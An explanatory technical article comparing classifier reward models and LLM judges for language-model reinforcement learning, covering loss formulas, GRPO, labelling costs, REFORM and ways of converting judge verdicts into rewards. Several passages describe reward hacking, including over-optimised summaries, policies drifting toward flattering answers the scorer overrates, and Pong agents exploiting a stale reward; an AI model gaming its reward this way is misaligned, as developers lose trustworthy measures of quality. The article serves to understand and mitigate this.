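# Classifier reward models and LLM judges for alignment training: cost, adaptability and reliance on proprietary models

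## What a classifier reward model and an LLM judge are

Once a language model can write fluent text, developers use reinforcement learning to shape how it behaves. The model answers a prompt several times, a scorer gives each answer a reward, and a training algorithm makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. Two kinds of scorer are common. A classifier reward model is a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number. Developers train it on pairs of better and worse answers, then freeze its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). An LLM judge is a large language model that receives written criteria in its prompt and writes a verdict on the answer. The choice between them affects how much a training run costs and how hard it is to change the criteria later, and it often determines whether the run depends on another company's model.

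Language models are first trained to predict the next word of human-written text. This objective "doesn't capture exactly what we want", according to OpenAI's 2020 post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, so later training needs a scorer. People want good answers, but human text contains many bad ones, and a model that predicts what a person would write may also make up a fact when it is unsure. For some tasks a short program can supply the reward, by comparing a sum with the known result or running tests on code. No such program can tell whether medical advice is careful or a refusal is reasonable, so another model has to score those answers.

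### The training loop

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into generation, assessment and training. Suppose the prompt is a tenant's question about a landlord who will not return a deposit. In generation, the policy (the model in training) writes four answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. In assessment, the scorer takes the prompt together with each answer and returns four rewards. In training, the algorithm changes the policy's weights slightly, making the word choices in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. The updated policy then answers the next prompts. A run often goes through thousands or even millions of batches of prompts, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The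 scorer's weights usually stay the same throughout.

Over that many rounds, the policy tends to drift towards whatever the scorer overrates. Reward hacking occurs when the training score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. OpenAI researchers deliberately induced it by training several policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising each to a different degree against the same reward model. People then rated the summaries. Past a certain point, more optimisation made the summaries worse. In one post, a 28-year-old asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in ungrammatical abuse.

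The usual safeguard against reward hacking is a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. It keeps the policy near the kind of answer that the reward model scores accurately. LLM judges are also vulnerable to reward hacking, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies.

### The classifier reward model

A language model normally ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a small one that turns the state at the last token of the answer into a single number, the answer's score. The model processes the prompt and answer in one pass and generates no text, so scoring an answer takes far less compute than generating one.

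The new layer starts out meaningless. It acquires a meaning from preference pairs, each of which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label, from a person or another model, saying which is better. Writing r for the score, the loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ of the score difference can serve as the model's predicted probability that a labeller would choose the first answer. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors, such as sports teams, from their match results.

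If the preferred answer in a pair scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted preference is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give a prediction of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the weights to push the preferred score up relative to the rejected one. The push is proportional to the prediction error, 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

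Only the difference enters the formula. Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5 but leaves the difference, prediction and loss unchanged. Two lemmas in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) show that if two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A score of 2.0 for an answer about deposits and 0.5 for an answer about medicines therefore does not show that the first answer is better. Sharing the network's weights across all prompts may make scores roughly comparable between prompts, but the loss does not require this when each training pair comes from a single prompt. This rules out some uses of the score, such as discarding every answer in a dataset that scores below 1.0.

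Developers often choose a convenient zero for a reward model's scores. OpenAI's researchers shifted the scores of the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't change how scores differ between prompts. Labels that compare answers to different prompts would put those prompts on a common scale, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, find no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only answers to the same prompt. They also argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. That is true if a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several answers, but less true of most reinforcement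 learning, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rewards each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the four answers to the tenant score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.61. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, and does not push the second either way. Adding ten points to every score would not change the result, so the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores does not matter here. But because of the division, scores of 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99 produce the same relative rewards, so four answers with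 nearly equal scores move the policy as much as four whose scores differ widely. Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the division. If all four scores are equal, the relative rewards are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### The LLM judge

A judge keeps its ordinary output layer and gets its task in words. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, who wanted a cheaper way than human ratings to compare chatbots. Their prompt, in paraphrase, runs like this:

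> Act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers to the question below. Consider how helpful, relevant, accurate and detailed each answer is. Ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Explain your comparison briefly, then finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

The question and the two answers follow. For training, developers often replace the general list of virtues with a rubric, a set of written criteria that may be specific to one prompt. For the tenant's question, the criteria could be that the answer names the deadline for returning a deposit and does not invent a law. The judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reads the whole rubric and returns a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion, and the training software combines these verdicts into a reward.

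A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A trained judge is a model fine-tuned for judging, and researchers often call it a generative reward model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained its judge with reinforcement learning before using it to score any policy. Several frontier models applied each rubric to sample answers, and the researchers kept the median mark for each criterion. The judge earned reward for matching those medians and for producing output in the right format.

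Zheng's prompt asks for pairwise scoring, in which the judge compares two answers. Pointwise scoring gives a single answer a mark or a verdict. A classifier reward model learns from pairs but scores pointwise. Pairwise scoring makes small differences easier to catch, and Zheng and colleagues expected its results to change less than absolute marks do when the judge model changes. But comparing every pair takes more calls. Four answers need four pointwise calls but six pairwise ones, and sixteen answers need 120 pairwise calls. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so a careful developer runs each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

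An LLM judge's scores and pairwise choices do not always agree. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet choose the second in a direct comparison. Pairwise choices can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of scores is consistent with all three.

### From human comparisons to judges

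In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour and a model learned a reward from the comparisons. OpenAI applied the idea to summaries in 2020 and to instructions in general with InstructGPT in 2022. Human labels were slow and expensive, and the same year Bai and colleagues trained a reward model for Constitutional AI on a mixture of human and AI preferences. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) calls this the first use of AI feedback in reinforcement learning, though a classifier still produced the rewards. Lee's group then used a judge's score directly as the reward, without a classifier. In a summarisation test, human raters preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time to one trained through a classifier on labels from a model of the same size. By August 2026, *Small Language Models as Judges for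 Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes proprietary models and large judges as the main source of rewards wherever developers train with rubrics.

### Four properties that come apart

This history led to a common contrast between a small in-house classifier with fixed criteria and a large rented judge that follows whatever instructions it gets. The two differ in four ways, which real scorers combine freely: whether the scorer gives a number or a written verdict, whether developers trained it for scoring or only prompted it, whether its criteria are in the weights or in the input, and whether the developer holds the weights or rents access to them.

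| Scorer | Output | Preparation | Criteria | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's reward model | number | trained on human preferences | in the weights | held |
| GPT-4 as judge, Zheng and colleagues | written verdict | prompted | in the input | rented |
| PaLM 2 as judge, Lee and colleagues | number | prompted | in the input | held |
| Judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* | written verdict | trained | in the input | held |
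| Probe, Xie and colleagues | number | trained on GPT-4o's labels | in the input | held |

The judge in the third row is a prompted model that gives a score without writing anything. The prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and the software averages the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model assigns 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 8, the score is 7.4.

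Xie and colleagues got verdicts from the same models in three ways, each time giving the model a question, an answer and one criterion from a rubric. The first method had the model write its verdict, and the second compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The third, the probe, trained a small linear classifier on the model's internal state without changing the model itself. They measured agreement with verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o by macro-F1, a score that reaches 1 for perfect agreement. On science questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.44 with written verdicts, 0.45 with Yes/No probabilities and 0.84 with the probe.

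Some of that lead comes from training rather than the form of the output, because only the probe had learned from GPT-4o's labels. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on such labels, the score for its written verdicts rose to 0.71. On a second test set with a more uniform format, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts were slightly more accurate than the original model's probe (0.90 against 0.88).

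The probe is also a classifier that takes its criterion as input, so it doesn't fit the usual contrast between classifier reward models and LLM judges. Principle-conditioned reward models, a wider family of the same kind, also take the criterion as input and answer in one step. The probe works as a training reward too. When the 1.7-billion-parameter probe provided the reward for GRPO, a policy's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score reached 0.594.

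Classifier reward models and LLM judges both keep fixed weights while the policy trains, so being frozen doesn't distinguish them either. A reward model learns from the starting policy's answers, and the policy's answers look less and less like those as training goes on. Lee and colleagues call this staleness and present using a judge directly as a cure. A judge was not fitted to that policy's early answers, but only experiments can show whether its verdicts therefore hold up better on the odd answers a policy gives late in training.

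A judge can be a small model whose weights the developer holds. In the helpfulness experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge was the smallest PaLM 2 model they used, and the policy started from the same checkpoint. Human raters still preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time. Paying to use another company's model remains common, though. *Rubricon* (2026) reports training runs in which Google's proprietary Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored the answers of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Developers who hold the weights can still depend on a provider for training data. The probe runs entirely on the developer's own machines, but it was trained to predict whether an answer meets a criterion using only GPT-4o's labels.

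## Training a classifier reward model: labels, data costs and retraining

To build a classifier reward model, a developer chooses prompts, samples two or more answers to each, obtains labels identifying the better answer, trains on the resulting pairs, checks the model on held-out pairs, and freezes the weights. Labeling usually costs more money and takes more time than computing. Many developers repeat the procedure because the policy keeps changing after the reward model is frozen.

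### Prompts and answers

A reward model learns about the topics covered by its training prompts, and public data leans towards a few of them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources to train a family of classifier reward models. They classify 40.4% of the prompts as requests for information, 32.7% as code, 10.9% as requests for advice and only 0.37% as role play. More than 95% of the pairs are in English. A reward model trained on that mix has few examples of what people say to a companion chatbot, for instance.

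The answers can come from the policy or from other models. Lambert recommends the policy or a closely related model, because each model family has its own writing patterns and the scorer will have to compare answers that share them. Other models' answers are cheaper, since public datasets already contain millions of them, often with labels. Liu's group first tried to sample new answers to its collected prompts, but gave up because of the cost.

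Some preference pairs can be made without a labeller. In mathematics, a correct solution can be the preferred answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. Lambert gives another example, in which the prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish with each sentence starting with the letter g. A model writes one poem with the letter instruction and one without it, and the first becomes the preferred answer. The preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one, so two wrong answers can still make a useful pair.

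### Labels

A labeller can rate each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, or compare two answers. Ratings are flexible because a developer can later pair the highest-rated answer with any lower-rated one. But two labellers may rate the same answer differently even when they would pick the same winner. Most developers collect comparisons. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for ties. Training usually keeps only which answer the labeller preferred and discards how strong the preference was.

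As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as biased but not very noisy. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but if an AI labeller consistently favours long answers, the reward model learns to favour them too. People also share biases, including a preference for flattering or long answers. Lambert credits John Schulman with the open question of whether someone other than the person who wrote the prompt should compare the answers, to avoid rewarding flattery.

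Human labels improve a reward model much more when annotators have better instructions and tools. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of answer pairs under different conditions, then added each set to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. With written guidance for each pair, the gain was 1.1 points. Under the full protocol, which also allowed search engines and AI assistants, the gain was 3.2 points.

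### What labels cost

Liu and colleagues put the cost of a human label at $0.10 to $0.70. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes, and fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week. For budgeting, they assume $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for an AI label made with human-labelled examples in the prompt. They assume $0.01 for bulk filtering, in which a reward model checks existing labels and an AI labeller is used occasionally.

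Expert labels cost more. Assuming an expert earns $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each pair, each label costs $5. A specialist doctor or lawyer could easily cost several times as much.

| Source of the label | Price per pair | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human, range in Liu and colleagues | $0.10–0.70 | $1,000–7,000 |
| Human, their budgeting price | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Expert, at the assumed wage and time | $5 | $50,000 |
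| AI with human-labelled examples | $0.05 | $500 |
| Bulk filtering of existing labels | $0.01 | $100 |

At the pace of Liu's annotators, 10,000 human labels would take three to five weeks. The dollar figures are probably low for anyone buying from a vendor. Some of the annotators were co-authors who worked without pay, and Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, small. At $0.70 a pair, $500,000 would buy more than 700,000 comparisons, which is implausible in six weeks, so vendors' prices are likely to be several times higher. Buyers also discard some of the data, especially from the early batches, when they and the vendor are still settling the instructions.

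Public datasets of human preferences are small by comparison. Lambert names two from NVIDIA, HelpSteer2-Preference (7,118 pairs) and HelpSteer3-Preference (about 40,500 pairs), as the largest recent releases. At $5 a pair, they would cost roughly $36,000 and $200,000 to reproduce.

### How people and AI divided the work on Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues used people to label a small part of their data and to guide the automatic labelling of the rest. In each of the first stage's eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on human-labelled ones. The software then searched the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to those in the test, fetching more where the model had done worse. It fetched eight for each pair the model ranked wrongly. For a pair ranked correctly with confidence p, it fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs at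 a confidence of 0.6 and one at 0.9. Several language models labelled the new pairs, each with similar human-labelled examples in its prompt, and the software combined their votes. This stage produced about a million pairs.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. The researchers trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. One filter kept a pair if its existing label agreed with that model and with either the best first-stage model or the AI labellers. In the end, they kept 26 million pairs.

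People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, according to the paper. The true number may be far lower, since nine months at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week comes to about 80,000 to 120,000.

Adding more data helped only after this filtering. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting set brought no improvement, while adding filtered pairs raised scores steadily. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Those pairs had passed through the whole pipeline, though, so their cost includes the human labels used for the filter. Reversing the labels on the discarded pairs and adding them to the 26 million raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6.

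In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with AI labels alone, without human guidance, improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human labels. The researchers suspect that their AI labellers were too weak, and cost kept them from using the strongest reasoning models of 2025 at scale. Today's models might narrow the gap between AI and human labels.

The paper's sample budget of $50,000 is too small for the data it lists. The 50,000 human labels cost $25,000 and the 500,000 AI labels cost the other $25,000, which leaves nothing for the several million filtered pairs. At the same prices, $50,000 would cover 50,000 human labels, 250,000 AI labels and 1.25 million filtered pairs.

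### Training, checking and freezing

Training usually lasts one epoch (a single pass through the data) because further passes let the model memorise particular pairs. Liu's group trained on 64 NVIDIA H800 chips. Processing 10,240 pairs per update instead of 256 cut computation by about 35% without changing the final result.

The developer then measures how often the preferred answer gets the higher score on held-out pairs. All pairs that share a prompt should stay on the same side of the training/test split, or the test will partly measure memorization. Even a good model can score well below 100%, because people often disagree about which answer is better. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless dataset, and it ranked 63.28% of 512 held-out pairs correctly. A sample that small has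 a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish similar models. Once a version passes, the developer saves its weights and stops updating them.

### Constitutional AI: paying the judge once per label

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an LLM judge labels the training data for a classifier reward model. As Lambert describes it, the judge sees a prompt, two answers marked A and B, and a principle drawn at random from a written list called the constitution. It picks the answer that is better and fits the principle more closely, and these choices become the classifier's preference pairs. Early versions compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, while newer judges tend to explain their reasoning before choosing.

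Training a classifier on the judge's labels limits how often the developer has to pay for the judge. Suppose each verdict costs one cent and a training run scores a million answers. Using the judge directly would cost $10,000 per run. Buying 10,000 labels to train a classifier would cost $100 once, and scoring each later answer would take only one pass through a small model. The developer saves the most when several runs use the same classifier.

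The classifier inherits the judge's biases and adds its own errors. The principles are encoded in its weights, so revising them requires buying new labels. Lambert suggests that newcomers start with AI labels and expect to add human ones as their operation grows. In some later work, both are used from the start: people label the hardest pairs and a model labels the rest.

### Why a frozen scorer goes stale

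A reward model learns from a tiny sample of the answers a policy could write. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) argues that an accurate reward model would need an impractical amount of feedback, and that one trained on limited feedback gives wrong scores to answers unlike those in its training data.

A policy can shift heavily towards such answers even if they are rare at first. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. It multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one answer in a thousand ends by praising the user, and the scorer overrates such answers by 2 points. A set of 10,000 preference pairs contains 20,000 answers, so only about 20 include the praise, which may be too few for training to correct the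 error. If all answers otherwise score the same and β is 0.5, the formula raises the share of answers with praise from 0.1% to 5%. If β is 0.25, the share rises to 75%, so most of the answers to be scored are of a kind that made up only 0.1% of the scorer's training data.

A stronger penalty slows the drift, but it also holds back real improvements.

### Fresh labels and continuous updates

The standard remedy is to pause the policy's training, sample its current answers, have people or a judge label them, train a new reward model on the old and new pairs together, and then resume training with that model. In the example above, 10,000 fresh pairs would include about 1,000 answers with praise once their share reached 5%, enough for labellers to expose the error. Each round of 10,000 labels would take several weeks and, at $0.50 a label, cost $5,000. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of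 data collection, according to Lambert.

Another option is to update the reward model while the policy trains. Every few hundred policy updates, the developer labels a small batch of recent answers, mixes in some older pairs, and trains the reward model on them for a few steps. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used this approach, with people comparing new clips of the agent throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, agents sometimes learned odd behaviour. In Pong, some avoided losing points but never scored, which led to extremely long rallies.

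Updating the reward model continuously requires a steady supply of labels and makes problems harder to trace. If the average reward rises, either the policy has improved or the reward model has started giving higher scores to answers of the same quality. Rescoring a fixed set of answers after each update helps to tell the two apart.

### REFORM: searching for the scorer's own mistakes

Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, looks for a reward model's errors before a policy can exploit them. It needs no new human labels. The method has five steps:

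1. Train a reward model on the original pairs and select the 5% with the lowest loss. These are the pairs that the model ranks most confidently, and earlier work by Pathmanathan found that such pairs have a large influence on what a reward model learns.
2. For each selected pair, write a new version of the preferred answer that gets a low score. A policy trained to give preferred answers proposes the five most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the partial answer with each one added. The software favours tokens that lower the score but are still likely under the policy, which keeps the text readable.
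3. Write a new version of the rejected answer in the opposite way. A policy trained on reversed preferences proposes the tokens, and the software favours those that raise the score.
4. Keep a new version only if it fools the reward model. A new preferred answer must score below the original rejected one, or a new rejected answer above the original preferred one.
5. Add these cases to the original data with the correct labels, and train a new reward model from scratch.

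The paper's printed formula for the second step favours unlikely tokens, but its code favours likely ones, so anyone who implements this step should check the direction of the likelihood term.

REFORM increased the Helpful–Harmless training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. RRM, a rival method that recombines existing answers into new pairs, used 340,296. REFORM's increase equals two new pairs for every selected pair, which would mean that the filter in the fourth step removed nothing. The actual training set may therefore have been smaller than reported.

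The researchers tested the new reward models by padding out answers or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words, then measuring how far accuracy fell. In the version published in July 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by 35–45% on average with reward models built on Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B, but REFORM did slightly worse on capitalisation.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on Helpful–Harmless and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test set has 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs, respectively.

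When the researchers fine-tuned the existing reward model on only the new cases instead of retraining it from scratch, its accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for moving away from the old model's internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.32%. A developer who plans to update a reward model with a small batch of corrections should therefore expect to need the original data as well.

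The labels are the method's weakest point, because no person checks them. For a prompt asking what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, the original rejected answer suggests dirt or cat litter and scores 0.73, while REFORM's new "preferred" answer is a rambling, badly misspelled refusal that scores −3.56. The new pair teaches the reward model that the garbled refusal is better. That may be right if only harmlessness counts, but few users would agree. The four tests used artificial changes to the text, and answers from a policy late in training may go wrong in other ways.

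There is some evidence that this kind of robustness carries over to training. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to withstand changes to their inputs. Policies aligned with those models won up to 59% of comparisons against policies aligned with a standard reward model.

The computing for one round of REFORM is cheap. Suppose a prompt and answer together average 300 tokens, 200 of them in the answer, and a rented chip costs $3 an hour and sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 46,790 pairs then takes about 50 minutes and costs $2.50. Using the search to write 4,253 new answers would take about ten hours and cost $30, because each token requires one pass through the policy and five through the reward model. A real run would use chips less efficiently and would also include training the two policies that propose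 tokens, so a few hundred dollars is a safer estimate. Having people check every new pair at $0.50 each would add about $2,100.

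## Setting up an LLM judge and turning its verdicts into rewards

A developer can start using an LLM judge without collecting any labels. The developer writes the criteria, chooses pointwise or pairwise scoring, decides whether the judge reasons before its verdict, and specifies the output format. Because the judge writes text and the training algorithm requires a number for every answer, the developer also chooses a rule that converts verdicts into these numbers. Before training starts, the developer should score a sample of answers with the judge and check the results for ties and order effects.

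### Criteria and output format

The tenant's rubric, which covers the deadline and invented laws, could also include a criterion for whether the answer suggests writing to the landlord first. Citing an invented law is a fault, so that criterion carries a negative weight. A judge can easily get fault criteria backwards, marking one as met simply because the answer is good. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes examples in its judge prompt to prevent this. If the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the answer is concise, the correct verdict is false. Under the same prompt, an answer must satisfy every part of a criterion but need not include every example listed after "such as".

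Zhang and colleagues tested how the format of this prompt affects training. They trained two small policies (1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters) with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, sampling eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on two test sets per subject, which gives 16 comparisons for each change of format. In the baseline format, the judge receives one criterion per call, writes an explanation, and then answers true or false.

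Scoring the whole rubric in one call takes fewer calls than scoring each criterion separately, but it produced the better policy in only 6 of the 16 comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter judge was more lenient when it scored all the criteria together, especially on those in the first half or middle of the list. The 20-billion-parameter judge changed much less. Scoring one criterion per call is therefore safer with a small judge.

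The output format also determines whether the judge reasons before giving its verdict. These judges return a structured record with two fields, a verdict and an explanation, and a model writes the fields in order. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the best or joint-best policy in 12 of 16 cases, including all eight with the smaller judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning first can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. Asking for a verdict with no explanation was best or joint best in only three cases. An explanation written after the verdict cannot change it, so the difference between those two formats must come from the prompt's wording or from chance. The gaps between them are all below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

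### Converting verdicts into numbers

The simplest reward is a single integer. Suppose a judge gives four answers to the tenant scores of 7, 7, 8 and 7 out of 10. GRPO turns these into −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 and −0.58, so training equally discourages all three answers that scored 7, even if one was nearly an 8.

The expected score that Lee and colleagues used can separate them. With p(s) as the judge's probability for each rating s, the formula is

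expected score = Σ s · p(s).

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to a score of 7 and 0.3 to a score of 8, the expected score is 7.3. If it assigns 0.8 to a 7 and 0.2 to a 6, the expected score is 6.8. The judge would most likely have written "7" both times. Calculating an expected score requires the judge's token probabilities, which some proprietary services don't provide.

With a rubric, the software can add up the weights of the criteria judged true and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the tenant's three criteria are naming the deadline (weight 5), suggesting writing to the landlord (3) and inventing a law (−4). An answer that meets only the first two scores 8/8 = 1. One that names the deadline but invents a law scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

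Pairwise verdicts need a different conversion, because the judge only picks the better of two answers. One option is to have the judge compare each new answer with a reference answer, and to use the probability it assigns to the new answer's label as the reward. If the new answer is labelled A and the judge assigns "A" a probability of 0.73, the reward is 0.73. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the reference is the answer the current policy produces when it always picks the most likely next token.

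The software can also ignore the probabilities and count wins. In a group of four answers, one that beats the other three gets a reward of 3, and one that loses every comparison gets 0. Alternatively, the judge can compare every answer with the same few reference answers written before training, and each answer's reward is the number of references it beats.

| Conversion | What the software reads | Example reward | Calls for eight answers |
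|---|---|---|---|
| Integer score | a rating from 1 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Expected score | a probability for each rating | 7.3 | 8 |
| Weighted rubric | true or false for each criterion | 0.125 | 8 per criterion |
| Preference probability | the probability of "A" | 0.73 | 8 |
| Wins within the group | A or B for each pair | 5 of 7 | 28 |
| Wins against eight references | A or B for each pair | 6 of 8 | 64 |

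### Why written reasoning pushes probabilities to 0 or 1

Token probabilities are most useful when the judge answers immediately. Suppose a judge would favour answer A over answer B in 70% of the explanations it might write. If it gives its verdict straight away, it can reflect that split by assigning a probability of 0.7 to the token "A". If it reasons first, it writes one particular explanation, perhaps ending with "Answer A is more accurate", and the probability of "A" may then be 0.99. On another run, the explanation may favour B and the probability of "A" may be 0.01.

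The judge's uncertainty is now in which explanation it writes, and a single run shows only one explanation. Averaging the verdict probabilities over many runs would recover that uncertainty, since 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 is about 0.70.

Wang and colleagues found that a pointwise judge that reasons before giving its label assigned the positive label a probability below 0.1 for 42.3% of answers and above 0.9 for 46.0%. Such rewards separate good answers from bad ones but barely distinguish between two good answers. Worse, when every answer in a group scores about 0.99, GRPO magnifies meaningless differences between the scores.

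### Ranking answers instead of reading probabilities

Wang and colleagues argue that a judge trained to compare answers should be used only to compare them. To test this, they trained a classifier reward model and a reasoning judge from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on the same human preference labels from HelpSteer3. They then used each one to score answers from a Llama policy of the same size, trained with GRPO on eight answers per prompt. The judge's runs differed only in how its verdicts were converted into rewards.

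| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Judge calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Classifier score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Judge, preference probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 8 |
| Judge, preference probability, no reasoning | 35.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 | 8 |
| Judge, wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 28 |
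| The same, with eight votes per pair | 40.0 | 57.8 | 47.4 | 224 |
| Judge, wins against eight references | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 64 |
| The same, with eight votes per pair | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 512 |

AlpacaEval2 gives the percentage of 805 prompts on which a grader, here GPT-5, prefers the policy's answer to one from an older GPT-4 model, with a correction for length. With that many prompts, the margin of error is roughly three points. The 2.6-point gap between the classifier and the judge whose verdicts are read from its probabilities could therefore be noise, but the 8.1-point gap between the classifier and the best ranking method is much less likely to be. AlpacaEval2 and WildBench both use a language model as grader, which might favor the same kinds of answers as the training judge. Ranking also improved results on MATH-500, where a program can check the answers.

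How verdicts were converted into rewards mattered more than the size of the judge. A policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge, using ranking against references and voting, scored 37.5% on AlpacaEval2, compared with 35.8% when the rewards came from an 8-billion-parameter judge's probabilities.

The comparison with the classifier is uneven because the judge learned from the annotators' written reasons for their preferences, which HelpSteer3 includes, while the classifier saw only the labels. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of the judge that could read the annotators' reasons to teach the judge that could not. The resulting judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate on subjective categories than judges trained only on whether their verdicts matched the labels. Some of the judge's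 lead over the classifier may therefore come from the written reasons, but they can't explain the rise from 35.8% to 41.3%, because the judge had the same training in both runs.

The extra calls don't explain ranking's advantage either. Using the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many calls as ranking. The probability method scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while ranking scored 36.4% when it counted wins within the group and 35.8% when it counted wins against references. Repeating the same comparison gives a more reliable estimate of whether an answer beats one reference, whereas comparing the answer with eight different references places it on a scale from 0 to 8.

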